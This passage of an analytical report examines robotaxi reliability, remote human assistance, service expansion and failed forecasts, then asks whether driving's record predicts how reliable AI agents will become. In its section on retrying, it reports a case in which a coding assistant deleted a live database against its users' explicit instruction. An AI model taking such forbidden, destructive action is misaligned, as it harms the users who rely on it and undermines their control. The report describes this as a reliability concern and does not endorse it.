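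Answers from people therefore bring human error back into the system. Suppose that Waymo's cars met 2,000 school buses a week, asked about one in ten, and got a wrong answer once in a thousand requests. Agents would wrongly tell a car to pass a bus about once every five weeks. Better software would make the cars ask less often, but as long as they ask, the agents' error rate limits how rare such failures can become. Human drivers don't set a high standard here, since five of them passed the same bus.

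### Whether the helpers are drivers

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that machine learning will keep encountering rare situations it can't handle, so people will have to help during this decade and probably the next. Even a car that always stays safe will sometimes get stuck. The helpers' mistakes can also cause accidents. In San Francisco, a Waymo agent told a car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had right of way. Anyone who makes that decision in an ordinary car is the driver, so Koopman thinks anyone whose input can directly cause a mishap is a driver in practice.

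Waymo told Markey that its remote agents don't steer, brake or watch over cars, and that the software makes every real-time decision. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo described an agent's answer as "just one additional input". Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. He suggested that Waymo's cars arguably drop from Level 4 to Level 2, where a human must supervise, for the tens of seconds while someone helps them.

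Waymo has the better case on the definitions, because Level 2 requires a person to watch the road and be ready to correct the car, and Waymo's agents do neither. But Koopman has the better case on responsibility. In Austin, the car apparently passed the bus because the agent answered "No", however the agent's role is defined. Koopman writes in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that the label isn't the real question, and that the industry is avoiding accountability for crashes in which a remote worker played a part.

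Even if everyone agreed on the label, we wouldn't know how much the cars depend on people. The companies stress that their vehicles are safe without help. Aurora, for example, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But a fleet that is safe without help may still need people to keep its vehicles moving, and a stop that is safe for the vehicle can still delay an ambulance.

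### The figure that would help decide

The most useful figure would be the number of times per million miles that a car could not have continued correctly without a person. This would exclude cabin checks and requests that the car resolves itself. Markey asked for a similar figure, the proportion of requests in which a human's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo told him that it tracks requests by city and time of day, so it has the raw data.

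The trend in help per mile matters more than its level, and it should be measured in cities that a company has served for at least a year. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the service spreads to 15 American cities. Average help per mile could therefore rise because of the new cities even while it falls in all the old ones. A rate that keeps falling in the old cities with each doubling of miles would support the delay claim. A rate that levels off while the company is still trying to reduce it would support the ceiling or bounded-domain claim.

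Staffing offers a cruder test that outsiders could carry out. Suppose that cars ask for help only in unfamiliar situations, and that the share of unfamiliar driving falls as in the earlier model of the long tail, where a larger *s* means a thinner tail. Suppose too that staff numbers rise in proportion to the total amount of help. If Waymo's mileage grew tenfold, to 40 million miles a week, the 70 people on duty would become:

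| What happens to help per mile | Staff on duty at 40 million miles a week |
|---|---|
| It doesn't fall | 700 |
| It falls as the model predicts at *s* = 1.1 | About 570 |
| It falls as the model predicts at *s* = 2 | About 220 |
| It falls tenfold | 70 |

A large pool of staff can stay busier than a small one without keeping cars waiting, so staff numbers could grow more slowly than mileage even if the cars didn't improve. A company that learned from the blackout might also keep more people in reserve. Still, a company that needed nearly ten times the staff for ten times the miles would have a hard time arguing that its cars were coming to need less help per mile.

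Either measure needs to be read alongside the crash and violation record, because cars can also make fewer requests by proceeding when uncertain. Koopman believes many robotaxi incidents already happen because the car didn't detect that it needed help. Waymo's change for blackouts will reduce requests whether or not the cars cross dark junctions as safely as before.

Companies already report their self-driving cars' "stoppage events" to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter. California defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its reports as confidential and released the blackout figures as an exception. It also objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without expert review of each stop. Counting stops where help wasn't needed would make any single quarter's total too high, but would matter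 less for the trend if the error stayed about the same. The count also misses the many requests that staff answer within seconds, so it can't replace a full rate of help requests. But SFMTA has asked the commission to reject the claim of confidentiality, and several years of stoppages per million miles would be the first public record of whether Waymo's cars get stuck less often as they gain experience.

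## Where robotaxis operate, and how that compares with the forecasts

Anyone can see where Waymo's cars pick up passengers, though outsiders can't easily check how often the cars get stuck. Engineers, executives and sceptics have published dated forecasts about robotaxis for more than ten years, so we can test how well each of them understood the problem of rare failures by comparing their forecasts with where the service has spread.

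### From one suburb to 15 markets

In October 2020, Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix, Arizona. It started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. In June 2024, it began letting anyone in San Francisco order a car at any hour, in rain or fog (Waymo, 2024).

| Date | Markets with public driverless rides | Paid rides a week |
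|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1 | Not published |
| May 2024 | A few | About 50,000 |
| February 2025 | 3 | Over 200,000 |
| February 2026 | 10 | Over 400,000 |
| Late 2026 | 15 | Over 500,000 |

The ride counts come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the radio station WNAX and *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities*. The last count dates from earlier in 2026. Rides quadrupled in the nine months to February 2025 and then took a year to double, so percentage growth has slowed.

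Waymo aimed to pass a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but state data for California, where it has more than half its cars, suggest that it will miss that goal. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. If cars elsewhere were as busy, the whole fleet would give roughly 650,000 rides a week, but cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy.

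Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) estimates a much higher total, about 4 million rides a month. That is probably too high, because it assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which is close to the figure for all of California. His fleet table, credited to Bloomberg and Waymo, is more useful. It lists at least 3,800 cars in 14 markets on 1 September, with service areas totaling about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of the country's land. Las Vegas has since become the fifteenth market, with 24 square miles, and in late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five existing markets.

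Robotaxi service has spread to new places faster than to new driving conditions. Waymo's cars drive at night and in ordinary rain. They offered freeway rides in five of Waymo's 15 markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), but those rides stopped everywhere in November 2026 after California's ban. Waymo's cars are still mostly untested in snow with passengers. Denver, the company's most northern market according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), opened only in September.

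### How a new city opens

Waymo starts by mapping a city's streets and testing its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes these as the first steps in Germany. Engineers then compare the cars' driving with a proven baseline and refine the software where they find local peculiarities. Waymo claims in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count.

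When the company is satisfied, it removes the specialist and lets employees ride, then invites people from a public waiting list, and finally opens the app to everyone. The time between the first trips without a specialist and the first public rides has become much shorter.

| Market | First trips with nobody at the wheel | First public driverless rides | Time between | Service area, September 2026 |
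|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Autumn 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years | 350 square miles |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | August 2023 (first paid rides) | 17 months | Over 330 |
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | About 2 months | 100 |
| Dallas, Houston, Orlando, San Antonio | Weeks after Miami | February 2026 | At most 3 months | 50 to just over 60 each |
| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Under 2 months | 50 to 60 each |

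On 8 July, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that employee rides would soon begin in the three newest cities in the table. Eight weeks later, it published *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). These cities opened with about as much territory as Phoenix had in 2020, so the comparison isn't distorted by smaller launch areas.

The whole process takes longer than the table suggests. Denver had a year of testing before its first paying customers, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Phoenix, where testing began in 2016, had more than four years. The time from first tests to paying customers has therefore fallen by about three-quarters, and better software is only part of the reason. Waymo had nobody to copy in Phoenix, but by Denver it had trained staff, an established procedure and a safety record to show local officials.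 It also now prepares several cities at once, and in February 2026 its *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced that four had opened on the same day.

A failure can still delay a city's full opening after public rides have begun. Waymo began carrying public riders in San Antonio in February, but the floodwater incident in April interrupted service, and the city did not open to everyone until 14 October. San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on the same day, six weeks after their first public riders.

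### Tesla's large areas and Zoox's fixed stops

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025 with an employee in every car. It began running a handful of cars without an employee in January 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. It had about 25 driverless cars in Texas by April. The number of vehicles it had registered there for autonomous driving rose from 42 in May to 578 in October and more than 1,500 in November.

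A registered vehicle may not be in passenger service, or may still have an employee aboard. In mid-November, Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper, put the Texas fleets at 1,303 vehicles for Tesla and 1,305 for Waymo. But Herger's figures for September add up to about 500 Waymo cars in the state's four markets. Waymo is unlikely to have more than doubled its working fleet in ten weeks, so many registered cars were probably not yet in use.

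Tesla's service areas have grown quickly too. Its Austin area took nearly a year to grow from 20 square miles to about 245, according to Electrek (2026). Its San Antonio service opened on 9 November with 274 square miles, more than four times the area Herger lists for Waymo there. By then Tesla was also serving Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) lists the same cities and adds the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still have supervising drivers. The service began running around the clock on 12 November.

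The two companies' designs help to explain the difference in area. Waymo surveys streets in advance and uses several kinds of sensor. Claire Sands, a Waymo manager, told an audience in San Antonio that lidar is "the most important piece of the puzzle". Tesla relies on cameras and trains its network to drive without a detailed prior map. If that works, Tesla can add new streets at little cost and use cars from the same production line as those it sells to the public.

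Tesla still opens one city at a time and limits its robotaxis to a set area in each, a restriction that a car able to drive anywhere wouldn't need. The company says its robotaxis have caused no injuries, but that is hard to judge without a full record of their mileage. Understanding Robots treats Tesla's growth as a credible sign that the company believes its cars are safe enough. That is reasonable, but Cruise's managers also believed in their cars, so a company's confidence doesn't establish that its cars are safe.

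Zoox has grown more slowly and has about 100 vehicles. In Las Vegas it serves a fixed list of destinations, and in San Francisco most new riders must start at a Zoox storefront and choose from about a dozen stops. In July 2026, federal regulators allowed Zoox to charge for rides in its vehicles, which have no steering wheel, once state and local authorities agree. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 such vehicles over two years. Zoox can leave difficult streets out of its routes, so a good record on those routes would be weak evidence of how its vehicles handle unfamiliar situations.

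### The Chinese services and the stall in Wuhan

China has robotaxi fleets of a similar size. Baidu's Apollo Go had spread to 28 cities worldwide by mid-2026 and had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Its largest driverless area, in Wuhan, covered 3,000 square kilometres (about 1,160 square miles), more than three times Waymo's largest area.

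On the evening of 31 March 2026, around 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's main roads. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the stall to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's servers, which led them to stop where they were. Several drivers hit them from behind, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police reported no injuries. Baidu had not published the cause by September.

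This resembled the San Francisco blackout but was more severe, because the cars depended on a connection that failed for all of them at once. A final draft of a Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to manage safely on its own when it loses contact or remote help.

Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for all companies, which prevented them from adding cars or entering new cities. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that the rival services Pony AI and WeRide kept running where they already had permission. The article also describes an earlier freeze in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities had lifted the newer suspension by late July 2026.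 Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads.

Pony AI continued to grow. Its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a single service area in Guangzhou of over 1,000 square kilometres. It also reports that insuring one of the newest cars now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. This is a sign of safety because insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, though the price may also reflect competition for a large customer. The company still made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million.

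### What people predicted

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project before co-founding the truck company Aurora. John Krafcik ran Waymo until 2021. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions on his blog so that readers could check them.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019, Waymo was only starting to carry some Phoenix passengers without a safety driver |
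| Brooks, January 2018 | Door-to-door driverless taxis in part of a major American city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered them in San Francisco in 2023 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A more limited driverless taxi service in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025 | Waymo opened its tenth market in February 2026 |
| Krafcik, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars for Waymo in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars and over 500,000 rides a week in 2026 |
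| Urmson, 2019 | Hundreds of self-driving cars on the road within five years | Waymo had several hundred in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none until 2025 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla rides available to about half of Americans by the end of 2025 | Tesla served Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in the cars |
| Tesla, for June 2026 | Service in seven more cities | It had opened two of the seven by the deadline |

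Tesla came closer to the last target than to Musk's earlier ones. It launched in Miami on 3 July (The News International, *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' Service in Miami, expanding beyond Texas*, 2026) and then in Orlando and Tampa, but as of November it had not launched in Phoenix or Las Vegas. Waymo has missed targets too. InsideEVs listed Miami, Dallas, Washington, Nashville and London as places where Waymo planned to open by the end of 2026, and it has opened in three of them.

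Most optimists underestimated how hard it would be to remove the human supervisor. By 2019, Tesla's cars could already handle much ordinary driving under supervision, and Musk's forecast required only that they stop needing the supervisor. This took more than six years, even for a few cars in one city, because of the long tail of rare failures.

Brooks was too pessimistic about door-to-door service, predicting it nine years later than it arrived. His date holds up only if cars with remote assistants don't count as driverless. A Bloomberg Businessweek feature was also too pessimistic when it argued in October 2022 that self-driving cars were going nowhere after $100 billion of spending, since less than two years later anyone in San Francisco could order a ride in one.

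Urmson made the best forecast, though a less precise one, in March 2016. He told an audience in Austin that the technology might arrive in three years in some places and take thirty in others, starting where the weather was good and the roads were easy. Krafcik came to a similar view in November 2018, when he said that autonomy would always have some constraints. Both views are close to the bounded-domain claim. The record since then fits that claim well, but eight years is too short to confirm Krafcik's "always".

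### Why it took so long

Rare failures may be one reason these services spread slowly, but law, money, caution and demand can also hold a company back. To separate these causes, we need to compare pairs of cases that differ in only one respect.

The common comparison between Texas and New York can't isolate the effect of law on driverless cars. Texas has allowed them since 2017 and New York's traffic law assumes a person at the wheel, but New York also has more snow and denser streets. Comparing Tesla's service in Texas and California is a better test, because the company is the same and the cars are similar. Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but needs supervising drivers in California. Washington and Nashville also make a better comparison, because Waymo planned to open in both in 2026 and their winters are fairly alike, although Washington gets more snow. Waymo has opened in Nashville.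 In August, it had test cars but no riders in Washington, according to Domonoske, in *Are robotaxis finally here?*. Progress can be slower where cities have no rules for driverless service, according to *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026), a summary of an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive.

London provides similar evidence. Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* reports that Waymo, Baidu and the British company Wayve are unlikely to open there in 2026 because of technical or regulatory delays. The three companies use different software, so their shared delay suggests that regulation matters more than technical problems.

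State law only partly explains where and when robotaxis operate, though. Waymo has its largest fleet in California, which has stricter rules than Texas, and Tesla could legally have run driverless cars in Texas at any time after 2017.

Tesla's history in Texas also suggests that cost was not the main cause of the delay. Between 2019 and 2025, the company had factories, money, relatively cheap cars and a friendly state, and Musk was eager to start. It lacked only software good enough to drive without a supervisor. This is the best evidence that rare failures, rather than circumstances, caused the delay in those years, though it applies to Tesla's cameras-only design and may not apply to Waymo's.

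Cost matters more once the software is good enough. Waymo operates under the same law and uses the same driving system in Austin and Dallas. In September 2026, it had over 300 cars in Austin, where service opened in March 2025, and 100 in Dallas, where it opened in February 2026. Depots take time to build and fill. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* reports that Lyft, which maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville, opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October. Lyft's finance chief expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale and cites hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI. Part of the difference between Austin and Dallas may also be caution, since adding cars slowly limits the damage from an undiscovered fault.

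Caution after Cruise's October 2023 crash in San Francisco explains less of the industry's delay than one might expect. California suspended Cruise's permits but left Waymo's in place, and Waymo opened to everyone in the city eight months after the crash. By contrast, the stall in Wuhan stopped every Chinese company from expanding for about three months. Cruise's closure may still have discouraged investors or made other companies more careful, but Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 200,000 in February 2025.

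Demand is the hardest factor to separate from rare failures, because those failures can reduce it. Tens of thousands of people in each new city had signed up before Waymo opened, so a lack of customers didn't delay those launches. In California, a more mature market, Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41% to 48%. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, but Waymo may also have been positioning cars for new territory.

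The weak months also overlapped with the suspension of freeway rides after the work-zone failures. California rides averaged about 315,000 a week in June, fell to 288,000 in July and August, and reached 357,000 in September, after freeway service had begun to return. Other things change between summer and autumn, so the freeway suspension can't explain all of the change. But if it explains much of it, Waymo lost customers across its whole service because of a failure in a specific condition.

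Waymo's freeway and city-street services come closest to a controlled comparison. In November, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it had offered them, but kept driving on city streets. The company, cars, customers and depots were the same, and only the type of road differed. California ordered the freeway halt because the cars had failed repeatedly, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the order didn't apply.

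### What the pace shows about a ceiling

The wait between the first driverless trips in a city and the first public rides fell from three years to under two months. If present methods had already reached a ceiling, each new city should have taken at least as long to open as the last. Nor could the wait have shortened this way if the software had merely memorised Phoenix. This is good evidence that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy, at least on city streets in mild weather.

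Waymo chooses which cities to open first, and it has mostly chosen warm ones. It lists 30 American cities and regions that it serves or intends to serve. Most of the 15 it has not opened get regular winter snow, including Boston, Chicago, Detroit and Minneapolis, but Denver is the only one of the 15 it serves that does. If the easy cities came first, the time needed to open each new city could fall for years and then rise.

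The number of cars and cities also depends on how much risk a company accepts. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew more than 35-fold in six months, but outsiders can't tell whether its failures became rarer at a similar rate. A reckless company could expand as quickly as an excellent one. Slow growth is just as hard to interpret, since Waymo might add few cars in a city because its depot is full.

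Mileage can also grow while the cars need human help just as often. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, the nearest public figure to the one that Waymo refused to give Senator Markey. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Two quarters can't establish a trend, and the fleet's routes were changing at the time. If the rate stayed flat for several years, Waymo could keep expanding to new cities but would need more remote staff as its mileage grew, which would fit the bounded-domain claim better than the delay claim.

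The driving conditions a company adds and then withdraws are more informative than the area it covers. Waymo has added and kept driving at night, in fog and in ordinary rain. It has added freeways and withdrawn them twice in a year. It has handled floods partly by keeping cars away from places where water might collect. Service has grown in steps, with some conditions left out, as the bounded-domain claim predicts. This record doesn't show how long those conditions will be left out, because the companies have offered freeway rides for barely a year and have hardly begun to drive in snow.

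Waymo's first winter carrying passengers in Denver will be an early test of whether it can add snow to the conditions it operates in. Toronto, where the company hopes to carry its first riders in 2028, will be a harder test.

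## Whether the driving record carries over to other AI systems

People often cite Waymo's cars in arguments about other kinds of AI. Because robotaxis arrived slowly, some expect the same of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing code, managing email or running experiments. Others think driving has difficulties that office work lacks.

### Lessons people draw from driving

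The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that neural networks fail on outliers, cases far from their training examples, and that they have done so since he experimented with small networks in the 1990s. In his view, training fits a network to particular examples without giving it abstract rules it can apply elsewhere. A speaker who knows the rule "add -ed" can form the past tense of a verb nobody has used before, and a driver who knows not to run into big things doesn't need to have seen an overturned trailer to avoid one. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he adds that more complicated domains tend to have more unexpected outliers, which suggests that general office work should be harder to automate than driving.

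The driving record supports part of Marcus's theory. In simulated work zones, hand-written rules outperformed every purely learned planner tested. But most of the failures in Waymo's recall filings happened in ordinary situations, and cars can be safer than average drivers without a general solution to outliers. Waymo is also an imperfect test of the theory because its cars combine learning with rule-based checks, which is close to the mix he favours.

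Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that progress is a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. After a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, he thought the problem was nearly solved. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained two or three nines. He expects serious software to progress in the same way, because a single mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

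Taken literally, Karpathy's rule supports the delay claim, because each equal block of work cuts failures tenfold. The heavy-tail argument is less optimistic, since each tenfold cut requires a constant multiple of all the driving so far. Both can hold only if each block of work brings in far more data than the last, or if the system generalises better. Karpathy was describing his experience and gave no measurements.

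In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system produces better data, which improves the system again. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while cars have needed more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences. They accept that booking travel or answering customers is far less dangerous than driving, but think mistakes there are still serious enough to make it hard for AI agents to learn on the job.

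This argument is about how quickly agents will improve and doesn't imply that they will stop, so it is closer to the delay claim than to the ceiling claim. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the argument assumes many other fields will need real-world trials, as driving did. Its example of what such trials reveal is a group of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Agents that work alongside other agents may also behave in ways that nobody would find by testing them one at a time.

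### The case that driving is a poor guide

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, raised the strongest objection. Much of the decade that cars needed went into reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as someone waving traffic down a road. General AI models now come with much of this ability, so putting one to work in a new field might be like taking a current self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Patel added that office agents can use larger models because they rarely have to react instantly, and that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car.

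Karpathy largely accepted the last two points, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He doubted the first, because language models still make many mistakes and nobody knows quite how much general ability they provide.

Waymo's expansion shows why this disagreement is hard to settle. Waymo opened service in Denver far faster than it had in Phoenix, as Patel's comparison would suggest, but it has had to suspend its freeway service twice. AI systems could likewise expand quickly into a new kind of office work or meet repeated setbacks, and it may be hard to tell which before trying.

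Waymo now uses the kind of general model that Patel has in mind, yet it told Axios that better AI isn't enough. The company benefits if people believe this, since it has a long head start on newer rivals. Still, Patel's objection is more convincing about the first few nines of reliability than about the later ones, because a general model can make a competent demonstration easier to produce without making failures rare.

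### Driving and office work, feature by feature

The table compares driving with the work of an agent and gives the effect of each difference on the ceiling claim.

| Feature | Driving | Office, coding or research work | Ceiling claim for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often under a second | Usually minutes or hours | Weaker |
| Chance to retry | None | Often, at some cost | Weaker, if errors are random |
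| Checkable output | Crashes are plain, but near misses are not | Good for code and mathematics, poor for judgement | Weaker for some work, stronger for the rest |
| Safe way to stop | A stopped car can block a street | A paused program usually harms nobody | Weaker, if the agent knows when to stop |
| Cost of one error | Up to several deaths | Usually small, occasionally enormous | Weaker for most tasks |
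| Amount of data | Millions of miles, mostly uneventful | Huge amounts of text, but little of what workers know and never write down | Weaker for code, stronger elsewhere |
| Boundary of the task | One task in a mapped area | Open-ended, unless an employer narrows it | Stronger |

The clearest advantage AI agents have over self-driving cars is time. Cruise's car had about two seconds to brake for the pedestrian in San Francisco, while an agent can usually spend several minutes rereading its work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* makes a similar point about knowledge work, which needs little control of physical objects.

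Retrying helps less than it first seems to. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (tonyh2021, 2026), a blog post on coding agents, mainly contrasts cars, which cannot undo a drift, with code, which programmers can restore to an earlier version. But it adds that reversing an old decision can take more work than rebuilding the system. Some actions are also hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its users had forbidden it to do so.

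Retrying also works only when failures are partly random. If an agent had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, it would have solved only about two-thirds of them. METR runs each task six times, so a few of the tasks GPT-5 always failed might yield to more attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs about a quarter of the time.

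The value of retrying therefore depends on whether anyone can check the result. Programmers can run tests, but Gavran, in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, argues that tests reassure us about human code partly because we know the mistakes people tend to make. An AI agent may make stranger ones. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* adds that users often leave out requirements such as performance, accessibility and some kinds of security because these are hard to write down, so an agent's software can pass every test and still fail under heavy use.

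An agent that stops halfway through a task rarely endangers anyone, although one that stops while moving a company's records could leave them in a mess. The harder problem is knowing when to stop, a complaint Koopman also made about cars. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are better at estimating their average success rate, but not consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. On one of the two sets of tasks in the study, some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones.

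An AI agent's errors usually do less harm than a driver's, but agents also work much faster than people. Patel put the human driver's record at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. An agent that wrote code continuously would do seven years' worth of work in much less time, so the same error rate would produce mistakes more often. Karpathy thinks the harm from a software failure is "almost unbounded", which is true of a few systems but not of most office documents.

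Lower stakes also allow a company to keep people checking the AI's work. A robotaxi with a driver in it saves no labour. In white-collar work, however, organisations can get much of the value of AI while people still review and approve what it does, according to the Gies College of Business (2026). Rabanser and colleagues make a related point: if nobody can predict which tenth of its tasks an agent will get wrong, it can still help a person who checks its work, but it shouldn't run unsupervised. Agents can therefore spread widely at a level of reliability that would be too low for a driverless car, and their popularity doesn't show that they can be trusted to work unsupervised.

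Coding has an unusual advantage in data. Karpathy points out that programmers already work in text and have tools that show exactly what an agent changed, while nothing similar exists for slides. Patel replied that text can't be the whole explanation, since a friend of his had tried many ways to get models to write good flashcards and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that other work is harder partly because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and firms may not want to share sensitive records with AI companies. Agents may therefore have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm.

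The strongest reason to expect agents to have more trouble than cars is that their work can be much broader than driving, which Karpathy calls "one of thousands of things that people do". An employer can limit an agent to invoices from known suppliers, much as Waymo limits its cars to mapped streets, and the bounded-domain claim should apply to that agent too. But the claim gives little reason to trust a general assistant that accepts any request.

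The driving record is evidence of how competently a system handles unfamiliar situations, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a system stays within its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

### How reliable agents were in late 2026

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about one hour at an 80% success rate.

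METR fits a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. For Opus 4.6, going from even odds to odds of four to one shortened the task about 14-fold. Going from even odds to 99 to 1, or 99% success, would shorten it by about 14^3.3, or 6,000-fold, to about nine seconds. This extrapolates far beyond what METR measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to estimate it accurately.

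On the same curve, each further nine shortens the task by a factor of 80 to 90, or between six and seven halvings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continues and the curve keeps its shape, agents will gain a nine on tasks of any given length about every two years. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla is about the same pace, though the match may be a coincidence, since he didn't define his nines in comparable terms.

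The relation between task length and success rate may change over time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the 50% success horizon was about 4 minutes and the 80% horizon about 37 seconds, a gap of roughly six-fold. At that slope, adding a nine of reliability would take about 20 months. Commenters on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, said that the two horizons used to move together but no longer do for recent models. METR describes the two trends as very similar. The gap for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain, because METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026 and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the gap has widened, agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are getting rid of failures on short ones.

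Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the straight line. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes extrapolating down to nine seconds even less reliable. The estimated doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

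METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that adds longer and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

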